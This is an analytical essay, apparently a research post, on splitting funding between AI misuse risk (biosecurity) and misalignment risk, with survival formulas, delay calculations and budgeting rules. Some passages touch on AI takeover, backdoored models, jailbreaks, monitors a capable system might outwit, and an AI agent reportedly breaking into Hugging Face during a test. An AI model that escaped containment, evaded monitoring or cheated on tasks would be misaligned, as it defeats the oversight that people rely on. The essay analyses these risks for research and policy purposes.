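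Those catastrophes mostly reduce consumption, whereas a plague mainly kills people. Martin and Pindyck's sequel, *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2020), therefore added deaths to the model, valuing each life at seven times a person's lifetime consumption. The model included ordinary economic disasters and pandemics that occur about once in fifty years and kill about 4% of the population on average. People would give up around 10% of consumption to prevent the pandemics, and about 40% of that amount was due to the background risk of economic disaster. The threat of pandemics accounted for about 13% of what people would pay to prevent the economic disasters.

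For most decisions about misuse and misalignment, the costs are too small for the strange results to appear. The first three parts of Snyder-Beattie's biosecurity plan would cost about 0.001% of the world's yearly output, and paying for them would not noticeably change how much people could spend on alignment. But a long worldwide halt to AI development might cost several percent of future income. A government that agreed to one would have good reason to reconsider its other expensive precautions, rather than approve each because it passed a test on its own.

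### Superintelligence before or after other dangers

The survival formula leaves out one way the risks affect each other. An aligned superintelligence might protect people from later misuse, but surviving misuse does nothing to align a superintelligence. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) used this difference to argue for developing superintelligence before other dangerous technologies. His main example was advanced nanotechnology, which he feared people would use in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both technologies, whereas a superintelligence built first might remove the danger from nanotechnology. He concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

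The argument depends on the distinction between state risks, which accumulate over time, and step risks, which come from a particular transition. Bostrom later developed this distinction in *Superintelligence*. Reaching superintelligence sooner shortens the exposure to misuse of narrow AI, but building it carries a risk of misalignment whenever it happens, and people can avoid that risk only by never building it.

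How much hurry this justifies depends on the sizes of the risks. With a at 2% and b at 25%, humanity has a 73.5% chance of surviving both. If superintelligence came early enough to prevent all the misuse, the chance would be 75%. But hurrying would lower the overall chance of survival if it raised b by more than 1.5 percentage points, which could easily happen if researchers had less time to test their systems.

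Bostrom seems to have given more weight to this by 2014. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on a chapter of his book, he judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. He also thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, because it would bring superintelligence sooner and let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they had built. He still preferred superintelligence to come before other very dangerous technologies, but people could keep that order by slowing those technologies too.

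In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) is unsure whether superintelligence belongs among the protective technologies. If it helps attackers more than defenders, getting it early makes things worse. He also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since an imperfect ban can still be useful, like a front-door lock that a determined burglar can get past. But he finds it at least plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop good enough defences.

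Astronomy offers a more unusual reason to build superintelligence quickly. *Superintelligence 27* reports an argument by Kenzi Amodei that starts from the roughly 10²² stars astronomers can detect and the absence of any sign of another civilization. At least one step between an ordinary star and a civilization that spreads through space must be extremely hard to get past. If that step lies in our future, it probably isn't a superintelligence that kills its makers, because such a machine could spread through space just as visibly. This would suggest that something destroys civilizations before they build one. But the hard step may already be behind us, if it was the origin of life. One reader also replied that the known dangers do not look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilization. The argument is therefore only a weak reason to rush, though it is a reason to allow for dangers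 that nobody has thought of.

### What a delay costs

The same formula gives the price of waiting. Suppose governments could put off superintelligence for ten years, and the chance of existential misuse is 0.1% a year. Humanity would have about a 99% chance of getting through the delay. If b is 25% now, the delay is worth accepting when

0.99 × (1 − new b) > 0.75

This holds if b falls by more than about 0.75 percentage points, to below roughly 24.25%. The next table gives the smallest fall in b that would justify a ten-year delay under other assumptions.

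| Superintelligence risk without the delay | Misuse risk of 0.01% a year | Misuse risk of 0.1% a year | Misuse risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 points | 1.0 points | No fall is large enough |
| 25% | 0.08 points | 0.75 points | 7.9 points |
| 90% | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | 1.1 points |

A pessimist about alignment should accept a long delay in building superintelligence for a tiny improvement in the odds. They already think a good outcome is unlikely, so misuse during the delay puts little at risk. Someone who puts the superintelligence risk at 5% and the misuse risk at 1% a year should refuse any ten-year delay, because the misuse risk over those ten years would add up to almost 10%, more than the delay could remove.

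Most available estimates put the risk of existential misuse well below 1% a year. Ord's figure of one in thirty over a century for engineered pandemics is about 0.03% a year, and the tournament superforecasters' figure is far lower. Forethought's estimate of the risk that eighteen extra years would add is 0.1% to 0.2% a year, including the risk from war.

Ten years of research would probably lower b by at least one percentage point if people used the time well. If b fell by a tenth each year, as Bostrom assumes in his 2026 paper, it would drop from 25% to less than 9% in that time. With a misuse risk of 0.1% a year, waiting would remain worthwhile for about thirty years, until b had fallen to around 1%. Bostrom's own calculation, for people alive today, gave a much shorter wait because he counted deaths from old age.

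The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the extra time makes superintelligence safer. If only the careful companies stopped, b could rise during the delay. The calculation therefore gives much stronger support to an agreement binding all the leading developers than to one company waiting on its own.

### Whether AI makes misuse worse first

The assumption that the yearly risk of misuse is constant is also doubtful, since AI could change that risk. In *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), Michael Dickens replies to people who want superintelligence quickly to protect against engineered plagues. He thinks nobody in 2026 could make a pathogen that kills everyone, because the necessary science does not exist. AI that speeds up biology will bring that science closer, even if it refuses every dangerous request. Dickens does not see how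 people could advance biology in general without learning the parts that a weapon needs.

He imagines that people would have reached this knowledge within a hundred years without AI, and that AI produces a hundred years of progress in ten, so the danger would arrive by 2036. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also considers a century of progress in a decade. The last century of progress included biological weapons and the atomic bomb as well as penicillin.

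Dickens's argument is persuasive about the next few years, but it applies less to the total risk. Suppose a century of biological progress carries Ord's one in thirty chance of an existential pandemic, and the danger depends on the amount of research. Packing that research into ten years would raise the yearly risk tenfold, from about 0.03% to 0.3%, but leave the total at one in thirty. Dickens allows that AI scientists might be safer than human ones for the same amount of research. But governments would have much less time to notice and respond to each new danger, which could raise the total. An aligned superintelligence at the end of the decade could still prevent misuse in later centuries, as Bostrom hoped.

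The value of a delay therefore depends heavily on which technologies governments slow. If they held back superintelligence but let specialised AI and biology advance quickly, the yearly misuse risk might well reach 0.3%. A ten-year delay would then have to lower b from 25% by 2.3 percentage points, instead of 0.75, to break even. A pause that also slowed dangerous biological research would carry less misuse risk.

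Whether a pathogen could cause extinction depends partly on the defences against it, so Dickens goes too far when he says that the balance between attack and defence is irrelevant. He reasons that better science will raise the chance of making an extinction-level pathogen from about zero to something higher, however good the defences are. But a microbe that would kill everyone in an unprotected world might not do so if millions of people had respirators and air filters, which manufacturers can already make.

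One commenter on the post gave the example of software, where defenders who get a powerful hacking model slightly before attackers can use it to find and repair weaknesses. Another was less hopeful about biology, because mirror life and similar threats could attack almost any part of the living world. Even with warning, nobody can update every immune system the way they update software. A third suggested directing AI towards monitoring and defence instead of treating the overall speed of AI development as the only choice. If Dickens is right that the danger will rise before superintelligence arrives, that is a good reason to fund biological defences now.

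He also points out that the survival formula misses a link between the two risks. Misuse has the least time to happen if AI goes quickly from helping biologists to being able to stop every attack. But a fast change also leaves little time for alignment, so a is likely to be lowest when b is highest. The formula therefore understates the value of misuse work. For example, someone who thinks humanity will survive only if governments hold off superintelligence until 2040 should plan for fourteen years of misuse risk, because preventing misuse can secure humanity's survival only in futures with that delay.

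### Whether safety would require control of the world

Dickens also objects to how a superintelligence would remove the danger. If people still did their own biology, he argues, some could use what they learned to make weapons, so the AI would have to take over scientific research completely or watch and control everyone who might misuse biology. Even if a democratic government directed the AI, the citizens whose lives it controlled would have a say only when they voted.

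A strong objection to the hope of reducing misuse risk to zero is that the measures used, such as surveillance, could create other risks. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed surveillance among the technologies that could reduce many risks, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. An AI that prevented plagues by making a tyranny permanent would have caused an existential catastrophe.

Greatly reducing the risk of misuse requires much less control over people than eliminating it. Air filters and respirators restrict nobody, and checks on DNA orders restrict only a small part of commerce. A superintelligence could make such defences cheaper and invent better ones while people continued to govern themselves. These defences might not be enough if one person could build an unstoppable weapon in a garage, but nobody knows whether such a weapon is possible.

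The objection is therefore most serious for people who value alignment because it could secure a future of millions of years. Ordinary defences might not keep the risk low enough for that. A funder who wants to get safely through the next few centuries can accept a higher risk, and has less reason to fear that the measures needed to reduce it would be as bad as the harm they are meant to prevent.

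### How an early disaster might affect the later one

An attack that people recover from could still change how they handle superintelligence. Suppose there is a 14% chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in the next ten years, as the biology experts' higher estimate implies. If such an epidemic would raise b from 25% to 30%, that 14% chance lowers the overall chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, almost half the 1.5-point reduction from a 2% risk of existential misuse. If the epidemic would instead lower b to 20%, the overall chance of survival rises by about 0.7 points.

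A disaster could make people more careful, as when American biodefence spending jumped after the 2001 anthrax letters. Nielsen points out that public opposition seems to have stopped or delayed some nuclear technologies without an outright ban, by making them too expensive to develop. If investigators could show that an AI system had helped people carry out an attack, legislators might accept limits on AI that they would otherwise reject.

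But governments tend to protect people against a repeat of the last attack, as the United States did after the anthrax attacks. Another biological attack might lead to stricter laboratory rules and DNA screening while AI companies carried on as before. A commenter on Dickens's post argues that Covid-19 left the United States less prepared for another pandemic, with less trust in health officials and smaller budgets. This is one person's judgement, but Yudkowsky and Sotos also complain about how little governments did after the pandemic.

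Fear can also speed up a race. The United States built an atomic bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission, largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. A country that blamed a rival for an engineered plague might want superintelligence just as urgently, both as a weapon and as a defence. The EA Forum's entry on *compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change, which might increase tension between countries and so lead them to compete over AI.

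A plague could also have little effect in either direction. The 1918 influenza killed 4 to 5% of the people in Europe and the United States but, according to Martin and Pindyck, barely changed output or survivors' consumption. They also cite research on how plagues can raise living standards over time. If a modern plague of that size left the economy similarly intact, AI companies could probably resume work within a year or two.

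These few cases concern other technologies and support different conclusions, so they do not justify changing the estimated value of misuse work by much. They certainly do not justify hoping for a disaster as a warning. A smaller incident could provide the same warning with far less harm, as the break-in at Hugging Face may have done. The more practical conclusion from 2001 is that money can arrive very quickly after an attack and go to the wrong things. Funders could pay now for plans that cover AI as well as biology, so that governments have better plans to adopt if an attack happens.

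## Whether the two risks compete for resources

Misuse and misalignment compete for some spending, since the money for a respirator can't also pay an alignment researcher. Giving each its own budget line implies that all spending works this way, but some work reduces both dangers, and some may reduce one while increasing the other. Some researchers also doubt that the two dangers are different enough to justify separate lines.

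### Whether the distinction holds

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. His argument starts with the shift from AI tools to agents. Someone who misuses a tool carries out each harmful step themselves, but they can give an agent a goal and leave it to work alone. The agent then behaves much like one that adopted the goal by itself.

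Ngo thinks that engineers who try hard to prevent misuse will also do much of the work needed to address misalignment. A company that monitors what users ask for can use many of the same tools to monitor what its AI does. Finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behavior, is similar to finding a model that behaves well only until it detects a chance to misbehave. When a person jailbreaks a model, they find an input that gets it past its safeguards. One AI system could send another a message with the same effect.

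Ngo makes a similar argument about policy. He thinks militaries have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, although people usually discuss these weapons as a terrorist threat. The terrorist threat is a reason not to release powerful models for anyone to download. But states will have capable AI whatever companies release, so open models might mainly help the defenders. Misalignment also varies with the actor, because a misaligned system on one server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that a major military uses everywhere. Ngo would instead study "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs that try to gain power illegitimately. He thinks that, for most purposes, a coalition's size matters more than whether a person or an AI leads it.

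The two problems have real technical parallels, but they aren't equally hard. A company can close a malicious user's account, but a misaligned model may be serving every account. A monitor that catches a novice asking about viruses could miss a system that understands the monitor better than its designers do. Shah and colleagues treat misuse and misalignment as separate categories for this kind of reason. They accept that many real cases will combine the two, such as a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to steal a copy of it, and would respond to those cases with measures for both.

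One hard case is a president who orders an obedient superintelligence to disable all opponents and keep the regime in power for ever. This is misuse in the broad sense of deliberate harm by people, but if the president also controls the developer, it seems to fall outside all four of Shah and colleagues' risk categories, which they say are not exhaustive. It isn't misuse as they define it, because nobody is acting against the developer's wishes. It isn't misalignment or a mistake, because the AI does what its operators want. Nor is it a structural risk, because the president could have prevented the harm by not giving the order, and that category covers only harms that no one person could have prevented by acting differently. A funder who divided everything between respirators and alignment research would buy no protection from this case. Ngo's concept of coalitions does include it, which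 is a good argument for his approach.

His approach works less well for AI agents that cause harm nobody asked for. In 2026 experts disagreed about whether an OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face during a test had gone rogue or simply done what it was asked, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. An agent that cheats on a task isn't necessarily trying to gain power, so it may not belong to any misaligned coalition. Shah and colleagues define such an act as misalignment if the agent knew that its developer didn't want it, and as a mistake if the agent didn't know. Investigators may be unable to tell which it was, but a funder doesn't need to know, because stronger containment and closer monitoring would help in either case.

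Other harms come from people who don't want a disaster or an obedient AI to use as a weapon. *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* points out that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk of destroying it for a large personal benefit. A company that rushes out a dangerous system to beat a competitor fits that description better than it fits "accident" or "misuse".

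The distinction between the two risks is still useful for budgeting when a measure works against only one of them. Alignment training, for example, does nothing to stop a terrorist with a downloaded biology program, and respirators don't protect against an AI that gains control through money and persuasion. For other measures, a funder can ask which disasters they would prevent without deciding who would have been to blame. Abuse of power by the people who control an AI probably needs its own budget line, because work on the other two risks can easily leave it out.

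### Work that reduces both risks

Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, helps against both misuse and misalignment. A thief who copies the weights has the whole system and can retrain it without its safeguards. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) recommends strong security to stop reckless people from stealing and deploying unsafe AI, and to keep malicious people from having powerful AI that is aligned to them. Protecting the weights also makes it harder for a misaligned AI to copy itself to outside computers. Shah and colleagues suggest limiting how many people can access the weights on their own authority. This protection will be hard to achieve. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the CIA, the NSA, Google and Microsoft have all had severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

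Some testing before release also addresses both risks. If a model can't design a pathogen even when experts try to make it, users can't get that help from it and it can't design one on its own initiative, unless it hid the ability from the testers. Once a model has the ability, the two risks require different tests. Testers concerned about misuse act as attackers and try to get past the safeguards, while those concerned about misalignment need to find out what the model does when it detects no monitoring.

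Incident reports are useful whether a human or an AI caused the incident. A company that learns how an AI agent escaped from someone else's test environment can fix the same weakness in its own systems before human hackers exploit it. Reporting takes few resources, but companies have a reason to leave out embarrassing details, so voluntary reports will probably be less informative than compulsory ones.

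Biological defences would also hinder an AI that tried to use a pathogen. On Ajeya Cotra's estimates, halving the biological risk from human attackers removes one percentage point of existential risk. If one in ten AI takeovers would rely on a pathogen and the defences would defeat half of those, they would remove another 1.25 points at a 25% risk from AI. But a superintelligence could choose a different weapon. If it succeeded another way nine times out of ten, the extra benefit would fall to about 0.13 points. On these assumptions, protection from hostile AI makes up between a ninth and a little over half of the defences' total benefit. Cotra thinks it adds something but not much, which is closer to the lower figure.

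Grant totals don't separate out work that addresses both risks, so any estimate of its share of the AI budget is rough. The table uses Coefficient Giving's 2025 figures and assumes that most technical research, such as work on training and overseeing models, applies mainly to misalignment, while security and the training of new staff overlap more with misuse.

| AI safety spending in 2025 | Amount | Assumed share that serves both risks | Shared amount |
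|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | $157 million | 10–25% | $16–39 million |
| Security, field-building and other work | $194 million | 25–50% | $49–97 million |
| **Total** | **$351 million** | **18–39%** | **$64–136 million** |

Even the lower total is about as large as the $65 million that Coefficient Giving gave to biosecurity that year. Almost all of the biosecurity money could help protect against a hostile AI, but how much it would help depends on how easily the AI could switch to a different weapon.

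A project that serves both risks is a better use of money than specialised work only if it is effective enough against each. In the simple comparison based on Cotra's estimates, an extra dollar does about 2.3 times as much good on AI as on biosecurity. If a shared project is a fraction s as effective as specialised work on each risk, a dollar spent on it is worth s × (2.3 + 1), where 1 is the value of a dollar spent on biosecurity. It beats specialised AI work only if s is above about 70%. Protecting model weights might meet that standard, because the same security measures help prevent both theft of the model and escape by the AI. A general conference on AI risk probably would not.

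### When alignment makes misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that some alignment research reduces the risk from misaligned AI but increases the risk of misuse. They are discussing AI that surpasses people in virtually every intellectual ability. Such a system may take over if it has aims of its own, but if it reliably does what some people want, they could use it to dominate everyone else. A misaligned system would be a poor tool for a dictator, because nobody could rely on it to carry out a long plan.

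They don't think this conflict follows from the definition of alignment. If an AI served everyone's interests, there would be no victims outside the group it was aligned with. Partial alignment might also be enough to prevent a takeover without making the system useful to a tyrant. But partial alignment could equally produce an AI that helps with one devastating act of misuse and is still liable to take over later. They therefore look at what particular techniques do in practice.

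| Technique | How it helps with alignment | How it could affect misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering | Changes a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest or less inclined to seek power | The same method can make the model dishonest or power-seeking |
| Learning from feedback | Trains a model on ratings by people or another AI, so that it is helpful, honest and harmless | Helpfulness and honesty make it a better assistant for malicious users too, and a little retraining can remove its refusals |
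| Corrigibility | Lets people correct an AI's goals | Whoever gains control can give it new goals |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations and under attack | Could make jailbreaks fail, but might also make badly chosen goals harder to change |

Access to the model matters as much as the technique. Anyone who can use a chatbot can try to jailbreak it, but retraining requires more access. Only the developer can change the model's internal activity, unless the weights are public or stolen. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider misuse by developers the most straightforward danger. A company's staff already know how to change its AI's behaviour, and a government could force them to do so.

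Both risks also depend on whether an AI keeps following people's goals when those goals change. An AI that keeps only its original goals may come to disagree with its operators, which increases the risk of misalignment, while one that always adopts their latest goals would more dependably help them misuse it. A highly independent superintelligence with a firm goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to exploit it. But customers want an assistant that does what they ask, and an AI that refuses new instructions is also harder to correct if its original goals were wrong.

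*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) describes how governments and companies already use alignment methods for censorship, a purpose their inventors didn't intend. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe", and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions for refusal concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Censoring a model by removing material before training requires the most money and expertise but has the deepest effect. Hidden instructions in a finished chatbot are easy to change but more superficial.

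Censorship is far less severe than an engineered plague, so these cases don't show that alignment research will cause mass deaths. They are more relevant to the president with an obedient superintelligence, who would also want an AI that served the state. Ball and Hackemann call for competition among models, independent checks on what companies have trained them to do, public education, and more thought from researchers about how others might use their methods. They do not want alignment research to stop.

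Alignment can also prevent misuse. *Alignment is not all you need* suggests that it might help if the most capable models had safeguards that nobody could remove. But users regularly get around existing safeguards, and retraining can remove them.

Research that reduces the risk of an AI takeover can do more harm than good if it also makes misuse more likely in futures that would have had no takeover. Suppose a research programme replaces an AI takeover with an obedient superintelligence in one of every hundred possible futures. If there is then a 30% chance that somebody uses the superintelligence to seize power permanently, the programme still raises humanity's chance of a good outcome by 0.7 percentage points, because those futures were otherwise lost. But the same research might also make a permanent seizure of power one percentage point more likely in the 75% of futures that would have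 had no AI takeover anyway. That would lower the chance of a good outcome by 0.75 points and cancel the gain.

Nobody has measured this side effect. It is probably small for the techniques that make today's chatbots useful, because companies would pay to develop them without help from charities. It could be much larger for a breakthrough that let a small group control a superintelligence. Most of the conflict is therefore between preventing AI takeover and preventing people from abusing the same AI. Money for respirators or DNA screening doesn't have this problem. Biosecurity would conflict with alignment if people rushed to build superintelligence as a defence against plagues, but *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues against rushing.

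Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend putting more weight on laws and institutions, which can often reduce both risks. Their examples include risk assessments by outsiders before release, clearer liability for harm, a requirement to publish the case that a system is safe, and checks on who buys large amounts of computing power. Reducing racing between companies or countries should also help. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less sure about releasing model weights openly. This lets independent researchers study a model and prevents a few companies from holding all the power, but it also gives the model to anyone who wants to misuse it.

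Among technical approaches, they favour robustness and AI control, which aims to limit the damage that an untrustworthy system can do. They want researchers to look for methods that prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine control over an AI's behaviour. They also want tests before release to cover misuse by developers and by people who steal the model, and papers on alignment to include a short assessment of how others could abuse the method. This assessment would take little work, and a funder could make it a condition of a grant.

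### Whether talk of extinction distracts from other harms

Attention is also scarce. In 2023, after several prominent scientists warned that AI could cause human extinction, some academics complained that these warnings crowded out present problems. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It said this image also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute similarly urged people to concentrate on present problems (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2023).

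Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that flawed, less intelligent systems are more likely than a superintelligence to cause mass deaths, for example if a country used them to control nuclear weapons. It suggests that work on present concerns could also reduce the longer-term risks. Sotos makes a similar complaint, that superintelligence draws effort away from biological threats. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that other issues should not be ignored.

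In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) accuses *Nature* of overlooking a basic safety rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He compares AI to commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and thinks a technology that threatens everyone should be safer still. His rule is a good argument against spending nothing on extinction risk, but it doesn't determine how much to spend. Price wants one community to work on both near and distant harms.

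Häggström (2024) points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that whether warnings about extinction take attention from other problems is an empirical question. If AI safety and AI ethics, the field concerned with problems such as bias and privacy, share a fixed amount of attention and money, one must lose when the other gains. But interest in one could also increase the total and benefit the other. He cites an analysis by Grunewald, which suggests that attention and resources for AI ethics grew in the months after the warnings of 2023. General interest in AI was growing at the same time, so this doesn't show what effect the warnings had. He also reports an experiment by Friedrich in which people who had first encountered AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on AI ethics.

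Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. It consisted of three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

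The table shows how reading about existential threats changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
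| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

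The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm but didn't consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. Every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The only result that supports the charge of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual standard for significance and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The third experiment's unadjusted p-value implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distracting effect is still possible, but a large one looks unlikely.

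*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the study as a refutation of the distraction charge. The study is good evidence about public opinion, but it is of limited use in deciding how to divide effort between misuse and misalignment, because the immediate harms in its experiments were problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, not engineered plagues or attacks on power grids. No similar experiment has shown whether fear of superintelligence makes people more or less concerned about biological attacks.

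The participants could also raise their ratings of every danger at once, whereas a foundation with $100 million cannot give all of it to each of two causes. A ranking comes closer to a budget, because one item can rise only if another falls. The first two experiments included rankings, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of distraction on ratings. A test using five headlines also cannot measure the effect of years of news coverage, and members of an online survey panel do not write laws or approve grants. Gilardi drew a modest conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that public debate should not be "either-or".

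Warnings of extinction may not attract much lasting attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built around existential risk have not produced sustained public action, and that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. If they are right, people who want limits on superintelligence may gain more support by discussing those harms than by competing with them for attention.

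Grants are more direct evidence than surveys, but they don't settle the matter either. Between 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving roughly doubled its spending on both AI safety and biosecurity, so growth in one did not require cuts to the other. Biosecurity spending might have grown faster, though, if AI safety spending had not grown. People's time is harder to expand than a budget. Cotra urged generalists to leave AI safety for biosecurity, which would take workers from one cause to staff the other, and a legislator who spends a week on superintelligence has a week less for DNA screening.

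## Rules for dividing a budget

Estimates of the risks from misuse and misalignment don't by themselves determine how to split a budget between them. The usual economic advice is to fund whatever does the most good per dollar until the next dollar would do as much good elsewhere. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic cause prioritization*, gives the example of a grantmaker who wants to save children's lives. The grantmaker would start with malaria in sub-Saharan Africa, which killed 387,000 people under 20 in 2019, and turn to childhood cancer in the United States only after the cheaper ways of preventing malaria deaths had run out. Both causes might eventually get money, but malaria would get far more, and the size of the gap would depend on how quickly the good done per dollar falls as each cause receives more funding.

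### The logarithmic rule

If returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending achieves the same amount, a funder who divides a budget B into x₁ for superintelligence and x₂ for misuse should maximise

w₁ ln(x₁) + w₂ ln(x₂), where x₁ + x₂ = B

Each weight, w, is the size of the risk multiplied by the fraction of it that a doubling of spending would remove. An extra dollar adds w₁/x₁ if it goes to superintelligence and w₂/x₂ if it goes to misuse. Whenever one of these is larger, the funder can do better by moving a dollar towards it, so at the best split they are equal:

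w₁/x₁ = w₂/x₂, which gives x₁/B = w₁/(w₁ + w₂)

Each risk's share of the budget is therefore its share of the total weight. Suppose the risk from superintelligence is 25% and the risk from misuse is 2%. If doubling the spending on either risk removes the same fraction of it, superintelligence gets about 93% of the budget and misuse gets 7%. If doubling removes twice as large a fraction of the misuse risk, the split is about 86% to 14%.

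Small errors in the split make little difference. If 93:7 is the best split, a funder who chooses 80:20 achieves as much as one who divides a 6% smaller budget perfectly. An even split, however, is equivalent to losing about 35% of the budget.

Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* gives a reason to expect roughly logarithmic returns across a whole field. Suppose the field has many separate problems, that about as many take 10 to 100 years of work as take 100 to 1,000, and that harder problems are no more valuable to solve. Each group then yields about the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before. The pattern can fail at the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than the rest. Alignment might depend on one such discovery, and biosecurity funders could exhaust their short list of targets.

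### Other curves of returns

Logarithmic returns belong to a family of curves in which the value of the next dollar is w/x^η. The number η (eta) measures how fast returns diminish. The best split is then

x₁/x₂ = (w₁/w₂)^(1/η)

The table applies this to the same risks of 25% and 2%.

| η | Effect of doubled spending on the value of the next dollar | Superintelligence's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant returns) | None | 100% |
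| 0.375 | Falls by 23% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | 99.4% |
| 1 (logarithmic returns) | Falls by half | 93% |
| 2 | Falls by three-quarters | 78% |

With constant returns, the funder should give everything to the better cause. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* shows that a funder who is unsure which cause is better should still give everything to the one with the higher expected value.

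The other values of η are realistic enough to matter. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Coefficient Giving used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell's returns in 2021, but has since described returns to grantmaking as logarithmic "by default". The post links η to the supply of projects: a funder who accepts projects half as good as before can spend twice as much in total if returns are logarithmic, but more than six times as much if η is 0.375. At the lower η, the better cause can therefore absorb almost the whole budget.

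Cotton-Barratt's examples also depart from the logarithmic pattern. In one, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and people work on all of them at once. When total effort rises from 1,000 units to 2,000, the value of extra work falls by a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to an η of about 0.5. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9, close to the logarithmic value of 2.

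Nobody has measured η for alignment or biosecurity, and the two fields probably differ. Respirators have nearly constant returns until every critical worker has one, after which returns fall sharply. A funder who thinks the stockpile is worth its price should therefore fund all of it, then apply the logarithmic rule to the rest of the budget. The rule also fails for an empty field, where it implies that the first dollar has unlimited value.

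### What others already spend

In these formulas, x is the total that all funders spend on a risk. The 93:7 split therefore applies to the whole field, and a small donor should not copy it. If the field spends too little on one risk, the donor should give their whole budget to that risk.

Suppose Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025, $351 million for AI safety and $65 million for biosecurity, were the only spending. Under the 93:7 rule, AI safety should receive 12.5 times as much as biosecurity, or about $813 million. The next $460 million or so should therefore all go to AI safety, and any money after that should be divided 93:7.

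The answer is different with the figures for 2026. The field expected to spend $1.8 billion on AI safety, 12 times the $150 million that Coefficient Giving had granted for biosecurity by about September. If those grants were the only biosecurity funding, the next dollar would do almost equal good on either. But there are other funders, and Cotton-Barratt would weight each source of money by its relevance. If a tenth of the Pentagon's $1.61 billion request for chemical and biological defence counts, the total for biosecurity roughly doubles, and the next dollar does about twice as much good on AI safety as on biosecurity.

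Other donors' plans can also change after a funder makes its decision. In April 2023, GiveWell's median forecast was that it would raise $421 million in 2024 from sources other than Coefficient Giving, but it raised $307 million. Coefficient Giving explains that when GiveWell has less money, the best project it cannot fund is likely to be stronger. The shortfall affected Coefficient Giving's assessment less than a change in how it compared GiveWell's measure of value with its own, which made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better.

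### Four illustrative cases

The next table applies the logarithmic rule to two sets of estimates and two moral views. The figures are illustrative. The high estimates are a 25% chance of extinction from superintelligence and a 2% chance from misuse, close to Cotra's midpoints. The low estimates, 0.4% and 0.01%, are close to those of the tournament's superforecasters. Both sets also include a 20% chance of a misuse disaster that kills 400 million people but from which civilization recovers. The table assumes that doubling spending removes the same fraction of every risk.

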